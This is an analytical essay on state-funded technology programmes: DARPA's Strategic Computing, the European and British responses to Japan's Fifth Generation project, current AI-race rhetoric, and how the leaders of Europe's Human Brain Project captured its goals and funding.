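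The autonomous land vehicle was the application the public could most easily understand. Under the 1983 plan, it would cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, carry out a reconnaissance mission and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when existing machines could execute 30 to 40 million.

Clint Kelly, who ran the applications, set the milestones. He and a colleague asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly thought their answers were too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard.

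The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-ton vehicle and tested it in Colorado. In Roland and Shiman's account of the trials, much of which Branwen reproduces, the vision system could usually tell the road from its dirt shoulders. But dirt that other heavy vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac confused it, as did tree shadows, patches of fresh asphalt, and the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. It might find the edge of the road one day and miss it the next. Early in 1986 the engineers fitted a device to turn the camera on bends, and the vehicle swerved from side to side until it ran off the road. They fixed the software, but the 40-pound camera then stripped the device's gears whenever the vehicle stopped suddenly, so they had to scrap the device.

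Public demonstrations made the research narrower. A visible failure would have delayed Martin Marietta and damaged its reputation, so its engineers chose cautious methods and worked towards exactly what the next milestone required. One program treated the ground as flat, which worked on the test road but was useless across country. Another company's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the engineers couldn't even try it in a car park. An observer from BDM, a firm that helped DARPA manage the programme, worried that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin Marietta to cut corners.

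This is a real drawback of Cooper's approach, but it doesn't explain the whole failure. Several university groups worked on vision under the same programme without having to give demonstrations, and they did not solve the general problem either. Of all the branches of AI in Strategic Computing, vision fell furthest short of its goals and benefited least from extra computing power. By the end, the machines could take in images quickly enough, but nobody knew how to make them interpret what the images showed.

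### What the money did buy

Speech recognition went much better. DARPA had cancelled an earlier speech programme in the 1970s after disappointing results. In 1978 and 1979, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than people had thought. DARPA returned to the subject, and by the end of Strategic Computing its contractors had met their original target of building systems that recognised 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise.

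They succeeded largely by estimating probabilities from recordings and text. A program cannot distinguish "right" from "write" by sound, but if its records contain "turn right" many times and "turn write" hardly ever, it can guess that the word after "turn" is probably "right". This part of the programme therefore avoided the difficulty that stopped the expert systems.

The parallel computers were also a technical success. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, had designed the Connection Machine to help computers reason. It would use tens of thousands of very simple processors, each with a small memory, so that every fact in a large store of knowledge could have its own processor. His company, Thinking Machines, finished a prototype with 16,000 processors in May 1985, six weeks early, and one with about 65,000 by the end of the year. It put the larger machine on sale the following spring.

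But much of the machine's use was in science and engineering, for problems such as simulating fluid flow. It was hard to program, and many of the machines apparently stood idle. DARPA bought about half of the first dozen. The machine's maker, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994.

Branwen still counts DARPA's investment in parallel computing as a big success because it showed that people could build, program and sell systems with thousands of processors. Many later designs draw on projects that DARPA funded in the 1980s. But a British company was already selling a computer with 4,096 processors when Hillis began, so DARPA probably did more to speed up this technology than to create it.

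How DARPA spent the money seems to have mattered. Stephen Squires, who managed the work on computer design, funded many competing ideas, developed them in stages and dropped the weaker ones. He cancelled Columbia University's Non-Von computer, but the Connection Machine's designers adopted its method of reading many disks at once. By contrast, the National Security Agency, where Squires had worked before, tried to build a single machine a thousand times as powerful as the best supercomputer. The agency took more than a year to write its requirements, and the technology had advanced by the time contractors produced designs, so it gave up in 1988.

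DARPA was less successful when it chose specialised computers for its researchers. It bought more than 100 machines built to run LISP, at list prices of about $50,000 to $100,000 each, though it negotiated large discounts. By early 1986 the researchers preferred cheaper general-purpose workstations, which had become powerful enough to do the same work. Ordinary processors were similarly overtaking the specialised machines that ICOT's engineers were building in Tokyo.

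MOSIS, a service that made chips to order, was probably the best value for money. A production run cost $50,000 to $60,000, far too much for a student with one design to test. MOSIS collected designs over the ARPANET, put many on the same silicon wafers, hired a commercial factory to make them and posted the finished chips back. At the end of the 1980s, a researcher could get a small chip made in roughly eight weeks for about $258. MOSIS handled more than 12,000 projects in that decade, some of which led to the processors in Sun Microsystems' workstations and to the graphics chips on which Silicon Graphics was founded.

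It is unusually clear that the market would not have sustained MOSIS without government money. A private company that tried to offer the same service was out of business by 1984. A study of whether MOSIS could become a business found that universities accounted for 89 percent of its use and commercial customers for 1.5 percent, and concluded that investors would not want it. Strategic Computing can take only part of the credit, because it enlarged a service that had opened in January 1981, almost three years before the programme began.

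### Did one program repay everything?

Expert systems did come into use in military planning, where the facts were already in a computer and the task did not require machine vision. The Navy's battle management project had a test room beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The room received the same data as the headquarters, and experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. The Navy also decided what the system should do, so DARPA did not have to guess.

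The most famous success of this kind is DART, a program that American planners used to organise transport and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. Branwen reports that Roland and Shiman write that DART saved the Defense Department more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. In the 2002 article they cite, Hedberg reports a larger claim by Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, that DART had within a few months repaid the agency's entire 30 years of investment in AI.

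Reis was in a good position to know, but he was also describing his own agency's work. Branwen mentions no calculation behind either version. Such a calculation would require an estimate of what the same war would have cost with the old planning methods, or with other software the planners might have used.

A saving of that size is possible. If it cost $20 billion to move and supply the troops, a plan that was 5 percent cheaper would save $1 billion. But Branwen observes that this might mainly reflect how expensive wars are, or how inefficient military planning had been. The return would also have come from a single lucky use, since without the war the same program would have repaid very little by 1991. DART was probably useful, since planners relied on it for a real war, but the claim that it paid for decades of research rests on one official's statement.

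### Managers with a free hand

DARPA had no laboratories of its own. Its programme managers, who often served for only two or three years, chose the projects and had wide freedom to enlarge or end them. One manager, Barry Leiner, who was funding the early development of the Internet, refused Strategic Computing money because he already had enough and feared that a billion-dollar programme would attract the attention of Congress.

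Allen Sears, a naval officer who supervised the expert-system contracts, was not an expert in the field. He relied on meetings, held about twice a year, at which the researchers reported to one another. Because they avoided embarrassing a colleague in front of him, he watched the audience as well as the speaker. If the speaker seemed nervous and the audience bored, he concluded that the project was in trouble.

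This system let DARPA change direction quickly, but nobody stayed long enough to coordinate work across the layers of the pyramid. Conway, Cooper and Kahn all left in 1985. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency had six permanent directors, and its main computing office had five heads. From early 1985 to June 1986, Strategic Computing was not a separate unit within DARPA. Congress also cut the agency's research budget at the end of 1985.

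The goal changed along with the people. Saul Amarel, who followed Kahn, thought general AI had been too ambitious from the start and concentrated on particular military systems. Schwartz was even more sceptical. In 1987 Squires drafted a plan to pursue computers that could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second, which scientists wanted but had little to do with reasoning. According to Salisbury, a plan for a second phase moved "machine intelligence" from its own level of the pyramid into a general category called software. DARPA never published that plan. After 1988 its annual reports and testimony to Congress no longer mentioned Strategic Computing, and by 1990 the AI goals were gone. The remaining work continued under the name "high performance computing".

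DARPA was sensible to drop a goal that could not be reached, and doing so saved money. ICOT might have kept spending in the same situation, because the people judging its method were the ones who had chosen it. But DARPA dropped the goal so quietly that it never had to tell Congress that the programme's main promise had failed, or explain why. Taxpayers got a successful computing programme under a new name, and the next people to propose a large AI programme had no official account of what had gone wrong with this one.

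### Whether an agency can ripen a technology

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection". Its managers developed some good components but could not join them into a working system. Roland and Shiman think an agency doing basic research should aim for a broad range of abilities and leave others to combine them. That is close to what Kahn wanted before Cooper insisted on the applications.

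Branwen goes further and argues that no amount of coordination would have produced an intelligent machine, because the expert systems and the vision software did not work. On this view, the arguments between managers made little difference. DARPA's budget was also tiny compared with the world's total spending on research. An agency of that size can do what Branwen calls "surf", which means spotting technology that is nearly ready and filling the gaps that hold it back, but it can rarely make a technology ready before its time.

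Most of the programme's record fits this view. Speech recognition, parallel computing and cheap chip-making were all close to working when DARPA funded them. Neural networks fit it too, because they needed cheap computing and plentiful data, which neither DARPA nor ICOT could have brought about sooner.

The ARPANET fits this pattern less easily. Two researchers, one in Britain and one in the United States, had already worked out how to send messages in small packets, so the idea was available. But the computer centres that ARPA, as DARPA was then called, wanted to connect were unenthusiastic because they feared that outsiders would use up their machines' time. The agency built the network anyway, which it would not have done if it had only followed existing demand. The network attracted little interest until Kahn organised a public demonstration in 1972.

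Driverless cars are the other good counter-example. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one drove a little over seven miles. The next year, with a $2 million prize, five vehicles completed a course of similar length. Engineers from these contests started Google's driverless-car project, now Waymo, which carries paying passengers in several American cities. Branwen thinks the contests descended directly from the vehicles of the 1980s, and doubts that Waymo would exist without them.

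If that is right, the failed vehicle programme did have a large return, some 20 years late. But by then computers had become about 10,000 times as fast, doubling in speed every 18 months, mostly for reasons unconnected with DARPA's vehicles. After failing to solve the problem with heavy spending in 1985, the agency solved a version of it in 2005 for a few million dollars in prizes, plus the teams' own spending. This suggests that DARPA could speed up the last stage considerably, and that its timing mattered more than its budget.

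A more basic objection is that "ripe" may just be what people call a technology once it has worked. In 1983 Kahn and many others believed that expert systems were ripe, and they could point to companies making money from them.

Some people saw the problem at the time. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a generally favourable review of the programme's military uses. Two of the reviewers, Robert Everett and Frederick Brooks, dissented, doubting that AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Everett had worked on the SAGE air defence computers, and Brooks had led the software work for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s. Brooks feared that a generation of bright young scientists would "beat fruitlessly on unripe real problems". He recommended powerful small computers instead, which commercial firms were already improving. Within two years DARPA's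 own researchers were asking for them.

Branwen's essay also suggests checking in advance whether a method keeps improving with more computing power and data. Expert systems did not, and DARPA could have found that out with a few larger trials before basing three military projects on them. Today's neural networks do keep improving, but that doesn't guarantee they will gain the abilities they still lack.

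## Whether one country's programme sets off others

Opponents of a national AI programme warn that it would provoke other countries into starting their own. The events of the 1980s seem to support this only in part. Japan presented its Fifth Generation plan to foreign researchers in October 1981, and by February 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community all had large computing programmes. But the Community had begun planning before Japan's announcement, and the governments that reacted to Japan were also responding to people at home who wanted money for research.

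### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1980 | The European Commission discusses a common technology strategy with ten large electronics firms |
| October 1981 | Japan presents the Fifth Generation plan in Tokyo |
| Late 1981 | The Commission invites twelve firms to plan joint research |
| August 1982 | American companies incorporate a research consortium, MCC |
| Autumn 1982 | The Alvey committee reports to the British government |
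| December 1982 | The Community's member states approve a pilot phase of ESPRIT |
| 1983 | Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck publish *The Fifth Generation* |
| April 1983 | Britain announces the Alvey programme |
| October 1983 | DARPA publishes its plan for Strategic Computing |
| February 1984 | The member states approve ESPRIT's first full phase |

The member states approved ESPRIT's pilot phase ten months before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, so Strategic Computing's huge budget can't have inspired ESPRIT, although *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018), a history of American AI, says it did. News of American plans may have helped ESPRIT later, since the Commission pointed to programmes in Japan and the United States when it asked for the full budget in June 1983.

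Japan's programme did not prompt ESPRIT, the European computing research programme. Sandholtz (1992), in *High-Tech Europe*, traces ESPRIT to Étienne Davignon, the European industry commissioner, who was already asking governments for a joint strategy in 1979. Europe's weakness in computing had been obvious since the 1960s, but each large country had tried to build up its own firms. By 1980 that policy had plainly failed, and research was becoming too expensive for any one company.

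Japan's announcement may have sped up approval of the ESPRIT pilot. The pilot took seven months from first proposal to approval, whereas the Community had taken more than two years to agree on an earlier microelectronics programme worth 40 million European units of account. Sandholtz gives most of the credit to the twelve firms, which wrote the plan and then lobbied their own governments for it. Fear of Japan was one of their arguments, along with fear of IBM.

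Britain is the clearest case of a direct response. John Alvey, British Telecom's research director, wrote that the government had set up the committee he led in response to the Japanese programme (Alvey (1983), in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*). Lord Trefgarne, the minister who announced the British programme in the House of Lords, said that Japan was making a major national effort and Britain clearly had to respond. When another peer asked how much Japan was spending, he said he had no reliable figures beyond those in the committee's report, but was sure the amount was "fairly substantial" (Hansard).

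Margaret Thatcher's government disliked industrial subsidies, and an opposition peer teased Trefgarne about its conversion to them. Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* says that below ministerial level, quarrels between departments and hostility between academic and industrial researchers had also held Britain back until the committee reported. Many people had wanted such a programme, and Japan gave them a reason that ministers would accept.

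The Europeans mostly copied the way Japan organised research, not the machine it planned to build. Neither Alvey nor ESPRIT was built around logic programming. An early member of the Commission's team told Sandholtz that the team had in mind Japan's practice of having companies cooperate on early research and then compete on products. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, also thinks Japan's main influence was on how research was organised. He recalls that government delegations left the 1981 conference convinced that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organise industrial research.

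A later European programme, EUREKA, was more clearly a reaction to a rival. In April 1985 President Mitterrand of France proposed it as a civilian answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. He feared that American firms would gain from the military research and that European scientists would leave to work on it. Seventeen countries approved EUREKA in outline by mid-July, although Mitterrand had not specified its structure or content when he proposed it. Sandholtz adds that the American programme prompted this reaction only because Europeans were already worried about their technology.

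### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, contributed a lot to the campaign in the United States. Japan's planners had consulted him, and in an invited speech at the Tokyo conference he praised their project and called for more international cooperation. According to Garvey, he then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

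In *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, predicted that knowledge would matter more than raw materials in the economy of the future. They thought Japan had to dominate the knowledge industry because it had few raw materials. They saw its AI project as a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, which could leave America as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to start a large programme of its own, and called this essential to national defence.

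Feigenbaum later said his book had "a huge influence" on the creation of Strategic Computing because it won over congressional staff. He had reason to exaggerate his own book's influence, but his account fits DARPA's use of the Japanese threat in Congress. The book came out in 1983, so it cannot have caused the other programmes. By the end of 1982, the Alvey committee had reported, ESPRIT had its pilot money, and the American companies had set up MCC.

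The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a reaction to Japan by companies rather than the government. Thirteen firms paid for it, and a trade magazine of the time called it the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project. The Fifth Generation was only part of their reason, since they feared Japanese competition in chips and computers generally. One of MCC's best-known projects, Cyc, tried to write down human common sense as rules, and its staff were still adding rules decades later. MCC probably had more effect on the law. American antitrust rules made joint research risky, and Congress relaxed them in 1984. The European Commission made a similar change that year.

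The alarm was useful to the people who raised it. DARPA provided most of the American money for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the National Research Council, but had cut its support in the early 1970s when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum got round this loss of trust by pointing to Japan. Officials no longer believed American researchers who promised intelligent machines, but they might pay if they thought Japan was about to build them. DARPA later gave the contracts for its general expert system to the two companies Feigenbaum was involved with. Garvey also quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money."

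Garvey presents this as a deliberate plan, which is harder to show. Feigenbaum had staked his career and his companies on expert systems. If he believed they would transform the economy, he had good reason to worry when a rich country announced a national project based partly on similar ideas, and he could have meant his warning even though he stood to gain from it. Congress still had a problem, because the Americans best qualified to judge the Japanese plan were mostly AI researchers, who stood to benefit if Congress took it seriously.

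Some experts with the same knowledge were unimpressed. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written one of the first programs that could hold a conversation, reviewed the book in October 1983. He pointed out that leading American researchers had made almost the same claims in 1958, when they wrote that machines could already think, learn and create. A reader who checked the 1958 forecast could have guessed that Japan's would also take much longer than ten years to come true.

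### How real the threat was

In a 2019 article for the *Pacific Historical Review*, Garvey describes the Fifth Generation as the first large national AI project free of military influence and corporate profit motives, with open research intended for the public good. On his account, American experts portrayed this generous project as an economic attack, and policymakers around the developed world believed them.

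He is right that the project was open, but its planners had also hoped to strengthen Japan's computer industry. Feigenbaum and McCorduck exaggerated the project's commercial aims but did not invent them.

Their fear was also more reasonable in 1983 than it looks now. In the late 1970s the same ministry had organised a joint chip project among Japanese manufacturers. Davignon told European executives that Japan had caught up with the United States in chip technology in four years, with less public money than European governments were spending. Based on that example, it made sense to expect the next project to succeed too.

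Japanese firms overtook American ones in world chip sales in the mid-1980s, mainly by making ordinary memory chips well and cheaply. This was a serious commercial threat, but it did not come from the Fifth Generation project. The project attracted more attention because a thinking machine was easier to imagine than a better factory. Governments that funded expert systems to meet the Japanese challenge were therefore doing little to compete in memory chips.

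### What Britain got from Alvey

Alvey was meant to help British firms sell computing products and services worldwide. It covered software engineering, large-scale chips, the design of easy-to-use systems, and "intelligent knowledge based systems", which included expert systems. Brian Oakley, a senior research official, ran it from a small office in the Department of Industry. Most of his staff came from industry, and he reported to a board of industrialists.

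The committee had wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of some industrial projects, which would have brought the public cost to £234 million. Ministers set the rate at 50 percent for all of them, which cut that to about £200 million. They thought companies that risked their own money would try harder to turn the results into products.

*Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), the official evaluation of Britain's Alvey programme, found that it had been good value for the great majority of its academic teams and about three quarters of its industrial ones. Alvey had supported more than 300 projects, nearly 200 of which joined companies with universities, and had strengthened British computing research. Companies learned a good deal from academics, but academics learned less from companies, and companies learned little from one another. For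 some small firms and small projects, the effort of collaborating outweighed the benefits. The evaluation concluded that support for early research was necessary but could not make a whole industry competitive.

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley accepted that few commercially successful products had followed the Alvey programme, and blamed this partly on Britain's high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing. As the programme's former director, he had an interest in blaming something other than the programme. But his explanation is plausible, because a research grant pays for a prototype, and a company then has to borrow much larger sums to manufacture and sell the product.

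The government also left out the committee's request for 780 more graduates in computing subjects. When Lord Avebury asked whether the government would provide them, Trefgarne said he would need to take advice and write to him. Eight years later the evaluators concluded that support for research should at least come with action on skill shortages.

### ESPRIT and the twelve companies

ESPRIT was meant to give European industry the basic technologies to compete with Japan and the United States. To avoid disputes over subsidies, the Commission limited it to "precompetitive" research, which was years away from a product. One official liked to define "precompetitive" as anything two companies were willing to do together.

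The twelve firms had unusual influence. Their engineers did much of the planning, and the firms received about 70 percent of the money in the pilot phase. This is close to capture, although they were also Europe's biggest electronics companies and had suitable proposals ready. Demand was so strong that the five-year budget for the first phase ran out in three years.

Official judgements became less favourable over time. By April 1986 an independent review board had reported that ESPRIT was well established and on track to meet its objectives (EU Monitor), but the programme was then only two years old. In its report for 1993–94, published by CORDIS, the Commission said that ESPRIT had broadly achieved its aims of strengthening cooperation and Europe's technological base, and that later research should pay more attention to users and markets. ESPRIT produced some definite technical results,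 notably common standards that let different makers' computers work together, according to *Collaborative R&D, European Style* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the Community's spending, was harsher. It found some remarkable successes, but also slow procedures and many projects whose members had given little thought to selling the results (Tech Monitor). It concluded that ESPRIT had failed to make European electronics competitive, noting that Europe accounted for 34 percent of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9 percent (Tech Monitor). The 34 percent looks too high, since industry figures put Europe's share of semiconductor purchases at 19 percent in 1991. The 9 percent is more believable, since one estimate put European companies' share of world semiconductor production at 13 percent in 1980, 11 percent in 1984 and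 about 10 percent in 1990.

Europe's position did not improve, though nobody knows how far it would have fallen without ESPRIT. The benefits to research are easier to see. Treleaven recalls that before 1981 European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. Ten years later his university, University College London, worked more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company, which was a success for European science but not quite what British ministers had been funding.

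Alvey and ESPRIT were worthwhile even though the threat from Japan was exaggerated, mainly because they met a need that existed before Japan announced its programme. The alarm harmed their goals more than their research, because ministers had to promise victory over foreign competitors, which a programme of early research was poorly suited to deliver.

### The brain projects

A similar sequence began in January 2013, when the European Commission chose to fund the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. President Obama announced the US BRAIN Initiative that April. Japan started Brain/MINDS in 2014, South Korea announced a brain initiative in 2016, and China's project formally began in 2021.

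There was some rivalry between countries, and Obama said he wanted the next job-creating discoveries to happen in the United States, not in China, India or Germany. But American scientists had proposed the core of his programme, a way to record the activity of whole brain circuits, at a meeting in 2011 and had published the idea by mid-2012, before the Commission picked its winner. Scientists in many countries could see the same opportunity, because new methods let them label single nerve cells and switch them on and off with light.

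The projects also had different goals. Japan's map of the marmoset brain, for example, built on its scientists' earlier success in breeding genetically modified marmosets. South Korea already had a law to promote brain research, dating from 1998. China spent several years planning, which suggests that it did not think it was losing a race. Later governments probably did copy the idea that brain research deserved a named national programme, and the European and American examples must have made it easier to ask for one. In 2017 the main programmes agreed to coordinate their work.

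The Alvey programme is much better evidence than the brain projects that one country's programme can cause another. A government opposed to such spending changed course within 18 months, and both the minister and the committee's chairman gave Japan as a reason. There is no comparable evidence that one brain project led to another.

### The language of an AI race today

American and European officials now talk about AI much as their predecessors did. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, says that America is in a race and intends to win it. It also says that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Feigenbaum and McCorduck said nearly the same about knowledge in 1983.

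The EU's special envoy for industrial AI warned in November 2026 that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Davignon had given European executives a similar warning in 1980, telling them they could either take an active role of their own or serve as assistants to the Americans and the Japanese.

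*“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) compares the two periods directly. A chain reaction is more likely now because China is a military rival of the United States, whereas Japan was an ally that depended on it for defence and whose project had no military side. In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with close links between civilian and military research. Japan's modest, open project helped to start programmes in the United States and Britain, so a central American programme to build AGI would probably provoke a stronger response from China.

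The other difference is that governments can now check part of what they hear about their rivals, which makes them less likely to react to a threat that isn't there. In 1983 nobody could test a Fifth Generation computer, so Congress had to rely on experts who wanted funding. Today anyone can use many of the leading American and Chinese models and compare them within days of their release. Governments would lose this check if the most advanced work moved into secret national projects.

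## Who controls the goals and the money: Europe's Human Brain Project

The twelve firms that planned Europe's ESPRIT programme also received most of its early money. The Human Brain Project had a similar problem thirty years later, and it is much more clearly documented. When the project began in October 2013, the scientists who had proposed it also ran it, divided up its money and received a share. Within a year hundreds of other neuroscientists were threatening a boycott, and by the spring of 2015 the project had lost its leaders and was rewriting its aims.

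### A human brain within ten years

Henry Markram made his name measuring the signals between living brain cells. By the late 1990s he was frustrated that neuroscientists published tens of thousands of studies a year but seemed to understand the brain and treat its disorders little better than before. He also had a son with autism and wanted to see the world as his son did. He decided the answer was to model the whole brain on a computer.

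In 2005 Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. His team began using an IBM supercomputer to simulate a cortical column, a tiny piece of a rat's brain. In a 2009 TED talk he said of a simulated human brain, "We can do it within 10 years", and promised to send a hologram to address the audience when it was finished. Stefan Theil's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, published in Scientific American, lists his other expectations: new drugs, fewer animal experiments, faster computers, robots with cognitive skills and possibly a conscious machine.

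In January 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's proposal as one of two "flagship" research projects. It announced a budget of about €1 billion over ten years, but this included large contributions from member states, few of which had committed any money two years later. The Human Brain Project had received €607 million by the time it ended in September 2023, but it had not simulated a human brain. Blue Brain, which Switzerland funded separately, had not done so either when it closed at the end of 2024.

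### Building a brain from its cells

A nerve cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. The voltage changes as charged particles pass through channels in the membrane. For one small patch of membrane, the standard equation is:

C × dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ × (V − Eₖ)

V is the voltage, C is the amount of charge the patch stores per volt, and I is the current arriving from neighbouring patches and from other cells. Each type of channel, k, has its own term, in which gₖ measures how open the channels are and Eₖ is the voltage at which the flow through them stops. The computer works out the right-hand side, changes V by the resulting small amount, and repeats this thousands of times for each second of brain activity. A detailed model divides one cell into hundreds of patches. When the voltage rises sharply enough, the cell fires and sends a signal to thousands of others.

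The equation is well established, but the modeller also has to know the shape of each cell, its channels, which other cells it connects to, how strong each connection is and how experience changes it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between them. Measuring every synapse at a rate of one per second would take about three million years.

Blue Brain's researchers therefore measured a sample and used rules to fill in the rest, such as placing synapses where the branches of two cells came close together. The model they published in October 2015, after ten years of work, had about 31,000 rat neurons, while a human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

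Many neuroscientists thought this method would leave out what mattered most. If a memory depends on which cells are connected, a model with statistically typical wiring has no memories. They also thought that even an exact copy would explain little about thought or emotion, just as copying a computer's hardware atom by atom would explain little about its software. Without a theory of what the circuits do, a modeller cannot tell which details to include, or whether a simulation that produces realistic electrical activity does so for the right reasons.

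Markram's plan addressed the complaint about data. His team would first simulate a mouse brain, compare the simulation with experiments, and use the mismatches to decide what to measure next. This was a reasonable way to do research because it didn't require complete data at the start. But nobody could know how many rounds of measurement it would take, so the plan gave no grounds for promising a simulated human brain by a particular date.

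Limited computing power was another obstacle. According to the European Commission's ten-year assessment, supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of cells. At five minutes per simulated second, simulating one day of learning would take 300 days. Faster machines will eventually reduce that time, but they will not supply the missing measurements or theory. DARPA had the same difficulty with machine vision in the 1980s.

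### How the Commission chose the project

The Commission's directorate for communications networks and technology designed the flagship competition in 2009, partly out of fear that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing. Each winner would get at least €1 billion. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the revolt, told Theil that "politicians wanted to do something for European industry to catch up", and that Markram had told them what they wanted to hear.

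A prize of that size encourages exaggeration. According to Ebell, someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting version of the plan, and soon everyone, including the scientists, was repeating the larger promise. Ebell had taken over a troubled project and had some reason to blame how it began. But Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not take part, drew a similar conclusion. In *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 retrospective by Miryam Naddaf published in Nature and then in Scientific American, he doubted that the project would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

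A jury of 25 experts picked the two winners from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but most came from other fields, and the Commission never published their names. It told Theil that secrecy protected the jurors from personal and professional repercussions. Agencies often keep reviewers anonymous for this reason, and doing so does little harm when they award hundreds of small grants, because one bad decision wastes little money. Here, a single decision committed up to €1 billion, and outsiders could not check whether the jurors understood the science or had ties to the applicants.

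### How the proposers gained control

Capture, in which people who gain from a programme control its goals or money, happened here in a series of ordinary steps.

Markram had led the team that wrote the proposal, so he was the obvious person to lead the project, which EPFL coordinated. He sat on a three-member executive committee with Richard Frackowiak of Lausanne's university hospital and Karlheinz Meier, a physicist at Heidelberg. Each also headed a division that the project paid for: Markram brain simulation, Frackowiak medical data, and Meier computers that imitate nerve cells.

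The mediators who later examined the project found that these three controlled its board of directors, and therefore how money was distributed among 112 institutions. The board funded projects belonging to Markram and several of its other members. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards and reported to them, so he helped judge his own reports. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the mediators also complained that he chaired the project, supervised its administration and appointed members of its management.

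When the three men planned the project's second phase in 2014, they used their power over its goals to remove a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and decisions. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. The remaining core was largely technology, including the three leaders' own divisions. The cut also removed many of the people best placed to judge whether a simulated brain did anything a real one does.

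### The letter and the mediation

In July 2014, Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget, a neuroscientist in Geneva, wrote an open letter asking the Commission for an outside review of the project's science and management, and for an independent steering committee. More than 150 scientists signed at first, and the total soon passed 800. The signatories pledged not to take the project's money, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). Many also feared that such a large project would drain European funds from the rest of neuroscience, according to Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase*.

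In September the project's board set up a formal mediation. The committee had 27 members, some from inside the project and some from outside, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. In their 53-page report, published in March 2015, they blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and curing its diseases. (The Commission's assessment misdates the report to March 2014, four months before the letter that led to it.)

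The mediators wanted the project to set a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, and to build several smaller models instead of one grand simulation. They also asked it to bring back cognitive neuroscience, set aside money for outside teams, and describe its aims honestly to the public.

The board had already begun to act. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015). The project then announced these changes:

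| Task | Before the reforms | After the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Running the project | Executive committee of three | Governing board of 22 |
| Dividing the money | Board that the same three controlled | More open competition, with every group, including Markram's, reapplying every two years |
| Checking the work | Advisory boards that included Markram | New bodies for independent oversight |
| Cognitive neuroscience | Outside the core programme | Back in the core programme |

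In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, Mainen approved of the mediation but was not sure the changes would have much effect. He questioned whether the project would carry out the mediation's scientific recommendations.

It did carry out many of them, but doing so caused some problems. The Commission's panel found that the abrupt change of research groups in 2016 made the work on cognition less coherent, although the open competition that followed attracted very good proposals. The senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

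### Self-interest and the leaders' defence

The mediators' findings show that the project's leaders had conflicts of interest and that its rules did not restrain them. They do not show that anyone profited personally, or that the leaders' groups received more money than an independent committee would have given them. Meier and Markram were leaders in their fields and would probably have won large grants anyway.

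Markram's motives are even harder to judge. He had wanted to simulate a brain long before the Commission offered €1 billion for it, and Theil, who was highly critical of the project, accepted that Markram was trying to do good science. A leader would direct money to simulation whether he sincerely believed it was the most important work in neuroscience or wanted a bigger laboratory. The sincere leader may be harder to restrain, because he sees no conflict between the project's interests and his own.

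Markram described the 2014 quarrel as a dispute over how to fund the project's different branches. He told Naddaf that controversy naturally follows when science takes a new direction, and that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". He was partly right, because neuroscience was fragmented and a project that tries to satisfy every specialist will not have a single aim. Some critics also had a financial interest, since they had lost funding when the leaders cut cognitive neuroscience or feared that the project would take their funding.

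But not all of the 800 scientists had lost grants, and the mediation committee included members of the project. The leaders also defended the project's scientific direction more than its management, and a project can pursue a single vision while barring people from voting on their own funding.

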